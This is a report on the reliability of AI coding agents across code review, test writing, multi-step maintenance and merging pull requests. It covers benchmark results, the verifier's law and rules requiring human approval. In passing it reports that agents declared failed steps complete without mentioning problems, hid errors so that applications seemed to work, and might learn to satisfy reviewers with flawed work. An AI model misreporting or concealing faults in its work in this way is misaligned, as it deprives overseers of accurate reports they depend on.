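Higher average scores may not bring the consistency that deployment requires. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success but about one hour for 80% success. On the type of curve METR fits, horizons of 12 hours at 50% and one hour at 80% imply a horizon of about 11 seconds at 99%. That figure is an extrapolation, and METR says measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

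If the curve keeps its shape, though, the 99% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon. Going from 11 seconds to one hour would take about eight doublings, or nearly three years at four months each. METR expects roughly this pattern because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends. In early 2026, readers of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the 80% horizon had recently grown more slowly, which would mean that the high-reliability horizons were falling further behind the 50% horizon.

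*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while a combined score for reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

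Part of that result comes from the definition of consistency. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 whether the model always succeeds or always fails. A model whose success rate on every task rose from 12% to 50% to 88% over three generations would have a consistency of 0.58, then 0, then 0.58 again. By this measure, it would appear to have made no progress between the first generation and the third. Low consistency is expected from models halfway to mastering a set of tasks, so it doesn't show that they will stay inconsistent.

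Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tasks. As long as models make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail.

The findings on confidence are more relevant to code review. After each task, the researchers asked the model how confident it was. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate, improved noticeably in newer models. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help a reviewer decide which changes to inspect.

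This is the best evidence that one part of checking has lagged behind general ability. It comes from only two benchmarks, neither about software engineering. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Training for review and testing

Training methods could explain why agents learned to write code first. When reinforcement learning rewards bug fixes that pass tests, the model learns to run tests and read error messages because this helps it succeed. It is not rewarded for noticing faults that the tests miss. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is also harder to apply when success is slow to confirm, such as when a release causes trouble a week later.

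Code review is hard to reward in training because nobody has a complete list of the defects in real code. Suppose 80% of a model's comments are correct, but the answer key lists only half of the defects that those correct comments identify. If the model gains one point for each comment that matches the key and loses one for each that doesn't, it loses an average of 0.2 points per comment, so training teaches it not to comment. With a complete key, it would gain an average of 0.6 points per comment.

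Developers can avoid this problem by inserting the defects themselves. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to review code, partly on programs into which contractors had inserted bugs. The contractors compared critiques, and OpenAI trained the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. CriticGPT caught more bugs than people paid to review the same code, but also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Pan and colleagues likewise used deliberate alterations to teach a small model to recognize invalid review comments, and its detection rate rose sharply.

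Test writing is even easier to reward. FrontierCode automatically checks that an agent's new tests fail on the original, faulty code, and a training program could apply the same rule to millions of old bug fixes. The program could also reward tests for detecting mutants. These rewards would encourage an agent to look for unusual inputs and check outputs more strictly, but they would not teach it that the shop never discounts a sale item twice, because no automatic check contains that rule.

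The developers of the leading models publish little about how much of this training they do. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration improved because developers deliberately trained for it, but say they can't confirm this. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet train models directly to choose experiments, in which case the recent gains were a by-product of general progress. Under either explanation, current methods could still bring further improvement.

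### Missing measurements

No series of code review results is comparable to TasteVal's. In DoorDash's benchmark, Claude Fable 5 did much better than Claude Opus 4.8 as the investigator, but this compares only two models. Sashiko, which reviews Linux kernel code, also improved quickly, but its developer changed the model, the prompts and the review procedure at the same time. Test writing has a longer record because SWT-Bench dates from 2024, but the software around the models also changed over that period.

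Incident-Arena tested several generations of models on incident response under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded about one and a half times as often as Claude Opus 5, but the benchmark has only 20 tasks. Nobody has published two comparable scores for a complete release, from the merge through the canary deployment to a possible rollback.

Designers keep changing their benchmarks to remove faulty tasks, block new ways of cheating and add harder problems once models can solve the old ones. After each change, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless someone reruns the older models, which becomes impossible once a company withdraws them.

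A useful series of review tests would give every new model the same unpublished pull requests, tools and budget, and score its comments against the same list of defects. Engineers would review the same code with the same information. A set of 100 pull requests would be enough to tell 56% from 88% in the third generation of the example at the start of this section. Release tests would need far more attempts to show the reliability that a live service requires.

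## Which tasks are predicted to stay hard longest

Coding agents will likely struggle longest with tasks whose results take months to appear or depend on what someone meant but never wrote down. This follows from the "verifier's law", the best-known prediction on the subject, which the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in July 2025. Evidence from long projects partly supports the law, but also shows agents failing at work they could have checked.

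### The verifier's law

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* holds that the easier a task's results are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. AI will therefore solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five criteria:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scale: many checks can run at once.
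- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks real quality.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

A task that meets these criteria gives a model many informative corrections in a short time. The strongest examples are the problems tackled by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. One of these problems, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones, meets all five criteria.

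Wei also points out that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four criteria, and that AI has solved most of them. This is weaker support, because benchmarks that are hard to score seldom become popular, so there are few to compare with.

A task can also look easier to verify than it is. In another of Wei's examples, engineers need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. A quick check like that would have missed the online shop's failure, because the checkout was still working an hour before the index build blocked it.

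The main objection is that developers can turn human judgement into a training signal by collecting engineers' verdicts, training a model to predict them, and using that model to score other models' work. *Heimdall* (2025) partly supports this. It describes using reinforcement learning to train a model to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems. When the sample solutions to a problem were all right or all wrong, the model tended to learn how hard the problem was instead of how to find the mistake, and it learned better without those problems.

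But competition problems have known answers, so the judge was also trained on a task that is easy to verify. The only check on a design decision may be another engineer's opinion, and METR's experiment showed how often maintainers disagree. A model trained on such opinions could learn to satisfy a typical reviewer, including with work whose mistakes the reviewer would miss.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, draws a more modest conclusion from verifiability. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he thinks everything can eventually be automated and verifiability mainly determines the order. This claim is easier to defend, because a task's failure to meet a criterion makes training slower or less reliable but not impossible.

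### The criteria applied to software work

| Task | Criteria that fail | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a local logic error | None, once someone has a failing input | Anyone can run the input |
| Testing a stated requirement | Low noise, in part | Mutants represent only some of the faults programmers make |
| Judging long-term design | Objective truth, speed | Engineers disagree, and the costs appear months later |
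| Noticing that a request is mistaken | Objective truth, low noise | Code that follows the request passes tests based on it |
| Coordinating changes across teams | Scale, objective truth | There are too many combinations to test, and teams have different priorities |
| Preparing for rare failures | Speed, low noise | Usually nothing goes wrong, with or without preparation |
| Making an irreversible production change | Scale, low noise | Nobody can repeat it on the live system, and copies leave things out |

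On this account, agents should first learn to catch local errors and check stated requirements. For some of the other tasks, developers can partly work around the criteria that the tasks fail. For example, the shop could restore a copy of its 300-million-row table and time the index build there. This would reveal that the build blocks writes for a long time, but it wouldn't reveal a problem that occurs only under live traffic.

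Rare failures are harder to learn from. Suppose a precaution prevents an outage that would otherwise happen once every five years on average. A year without that outage is about 82% likely even without the precaution, so a quiet year gives little reason to reward the agent that proposed the precaution. Engineers can cause failures deliberately, as *SREGym* does, and score the agent's response the same day, but only for failures that someone has thought of.

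Recognizing when a request is mistaken may stay hard longest. Developers could plant mistakes in requests, much as OpenAI's contractors planted bugs in code, and reward agents for objecting. An agent trained this way could learn to question a discount that lowers prices below cost, but it would not learn a particular shop's unwritten rule about sale items.

### Repeated changes to one codebase

Most coding benchmarks start each task from code that people wrote and checked. An agent that maintains a project has to build on its own earlier work, so its bad design choices should make later tasks harder. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan et al., 2026) tested agents on chains of 3 to 11 pull requests from popular Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 53 of 80 pull requests when each started from the developers' code, but 35 when it worked through each chain in one continuous session,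 on top of its own changes. Sqlglot, one of the six projects, accounts for 10 of the 18 fewer completions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

In the continuous sessions, the agent kept its old conversation as well as its old code. An AI judge sorted 45 of Sonnet 4.5's failures and found that in 20 of them the agent had worked on an earlier request instead of the current one. For example, it was supposed to fix a function in pandas, a data-analysis library, but saw test results from an earlier task and went back to working on that task's feature.

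*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of agent-written code on later changes. The study used sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects, with a new session for each change. Agents attempted every later change twice, once from the developers' earlier code and once from their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code, and 14.0 points lower when the tests for earlier changes also had to pass.

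The disadvantage disappeared when the agents' inherited code passed all the earlier tests and did not already solve the next task. In those cases, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' code (95% interval −0.5 to 6.1). The disadvantage therefore came mostly from existing faults rather than from code that was hard to extend. The agents never saw the tests that would have revealed those faults, so the difficulty was largely that of finding a bug without a test.

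The result may not hold for large projects. Half the projects in the study had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and three changes are too few to show design problems that build up over years. Both models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, were also inexpensive. But the method could weaken one of the law's predictions. It measures how well code supports the next change without waiting months for a real team to make it, so developers could use it to train models in design.

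*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested newer models on much larger pieces of work. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, with two to four hours for each. One task is to write an interpreter for the programming language Lua, then upgrade it through successive versions of the language. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps but completing only 18.5% of the tasks.

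The gap between those two figures doesn't show that agents get worse as work goes on. If every step had an independent 56.8% chance of success, an agent would complete an eight-step task only about 1% of the time. But successes cluster. Across the nine models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Faults may carry forward from one step to the next, or some tasks may be harder throughout. Separating the two explanations would require starting each step from a correct solution, which the researchers plan to do.

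Success rates also varied by type of task. The models completed 15.0% of tasks that involved speeding up existing code and 13.9% of those that moved an old application to newer software, but 5.1% of tasks that added features and 2.9% of those that followed successive versions of a standard or tool. The verifier's law doesn't obviously predict this difference, because programs score all four types automatically. But in the two easier types, the agent can compare its work with what the old program did, as agents could in the rewrite of Bun. An agent's ability to check its work reliably may matter as much as its trainer's. The types also differ in how much new code they require, so the comparison is only suggestive.

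Agents often didn't use good checks that were available to them. In a successful run of a task on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Opus 5.5 built an independent test program and fixed the bugs it exposed. In a failed run, Gemini 4 Argon tested its work only against OpenSSL, another implementation of the protocol. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and in 52% of failed steps the agent reported the step complete without mentioning any problem. Training could reward more thorough checks, so this part of the weakness is probably temporary.

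Coding agents don't always fix a failure when it is pointed out to them. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on requests that changed as a user tried the results. The strongest model completed 72.1% of the tasks, but the 12 models together recovered from only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrective revisions.

### Changes that interact

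Two pull requests can each work alone but cause problems when combined. Suppose one of the shop's teams adds the 10 percent discount while another adds a €15 voucher. Each change passes its own tests, but nobody has decided whether a €110 order still qualifies for the discount once the voucher reduces it to €95.

*BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents queues of 32 or 33 pull requests for 18 real projects. The agents had to merge as many as they safely could, in an order that worked. Some changes conflicted, some depended on others, and the public tests did not reveal every problem. Only 8 of 324 runs handled a queue perfectly, while 226 (69.8%) merged something unsafe.

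Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 66.6%, on the main measure, which rates how well a model handles groups of related changes. A simple program that merged whatever passed the public tests and later retried what had failed scored 53.1%. When Xiong and colleagues gave the models a correct list of the relations between changes, scores rose by 22 to 50 points, to between 77.5% and 99.1%. The models nearly always respected the relations they found themselves, so finding them seems to have been the main difficulty. The researchers caution that they can't isolate a single cause.

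This task may become easier to verify than it first appears. A queue of 32 changes has about 4.3 billion subsets but only 496 pairs, so a company could run its tests on every pair. That would expose many conflicts if the tests cover the right behaviour. The researchers wrote the pull requests themselves and deliberately gave them many relations to one another, so the failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary queues. The benchmark also has no human baseline.

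### Missing context

Some failures happen because the agent lacks facts it needs. Human reviewers face this problem too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes understanding the context of a change as reviewers' main challenge, and proposes a process that carries the reasons for a change from one stage of review to the next.

Written rules are the easiest remedy. If the shop's AGENTS.md file contains a rule never to discount a sale item twice, agents can follow it. But someone has to think to write the rule and then keep it up to date.

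An agent can also misread a rule it has been given. Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five AI tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. In one example, a shop offers 10% off orders over $40, but the agent discounts individual items over $40 instead. A test with two $30 items would expose the mistake, so better testing should make it rarer. The researchers also found that agents hid errors so that an application seemed to work, and lost track of larger codebases. They expect that fixing many of the failures will require changes to the underlying systems and to how people interact with agents. They give no failure rates, and their tests date from November 2025.

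Longer memory can help an agent recall why a team made a decision, but it also gives the agent more to confuse. Sonnet 4.5, for example, returned to earlier requests. Looking things up when needed may work better. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that go beyond fixing bugs in a single project, Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 48.5 with the default prompt and 56.7 with one that encouraged web searches.

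Giving agents access to a company's messages and documents could produce a similar gain, since these may contain the rule about sale items. But records can also mislead agents. Amazon says one of its outages began with advice that an AI tool took from an outdated wiki.

### Rules that require a human approver

PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle card payments, allows automated code review. If a company uses manual review instead, someone other than the code's author must do it, and management must approve the result before release. In either case, authorized parties must approve every change to production systems, and the company must document the approval.

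The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports and take responsibility for its internal controls. Auditors commonly check that one person can't both write a change to a financial system and release it without approval, although the law doesn't prescribe code review.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires many checks on the most critical code to be independent. This normally means someone other than the developer does them, but the standard lets a tool provide an equivalent check. An agent could in principle fill that role if its makers could show it was reliable enough.

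Companies differ in how much human review they require. Intercom merges some pull requests with no human reviewer, while Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access after the Kiro incident. Osmani recommends in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) basing the amount of review on how much damage a failure could do, how long the code will last and how many people must understand it. Under such a policy, a company might let an agent approve a new button colour but not a database migration.

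Human review can also lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. Osmani cites data showing that merges with no review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high AI use. The data come from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work.

Formal standards change much more slowly than models. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS came out in March 2022, and some of its new requirements became mandatory only in March 2025. A rule written to address the weaknesses of today's agents could therefore still apply several model generations later. Companies may also want to keep such a rule because a person can be held responsible for a bad decision.

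### Forecasts and their record

Forecasts about AI writing code have been both too optimistic and too conservative. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was too early for the software industry as a whole, though by 2026 agents drove more than 93% of Intercom's pull requests. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the length of tasks AI could complete proved much too conservative within weeks.

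Some of the weaknesses that sceptics identified in AI coding have eased more than others. In Brodsky's 2025 article *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*, the MIT researcher Alex Gu named planning over long projects and inferring what users want as weaknesses of AI. The article also reported that models kept no memory of how a codebase had changed. Agents have since rewritten very large programs, and many now keep notes between sessions. Inferring what a user wants remains difficult, as the verifier's law would predict. Gu was describing the models of the time and did not say how long their weaknesses would last.

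Wei predicted in July 2025 that "in the next few years" AI would solve any solvable problem that meets all five criteria. It is too early to judge that forecast, but the rapid progress in formal proof is consistent with it.

People currently disagree most sharply about review. In June 2026 Monperrus argued against mandatory human review, partly because agents' SWE-bench scores had risen from about 2% with GPT-4 to more than 70% by late 2025 on the benchmark's human-checked tasks. Those scores measure how well agents fix bugs, not how well they review, and METR's maintainers rejected many of the fixes that passed. Osmani, writing the same month, uses agents to sort incoming pull requests but says the remaining constraint is "a person being confident the change is right". Better agents could speed up that person's decision by providing stronger evidence, such as a failing input or a proof.
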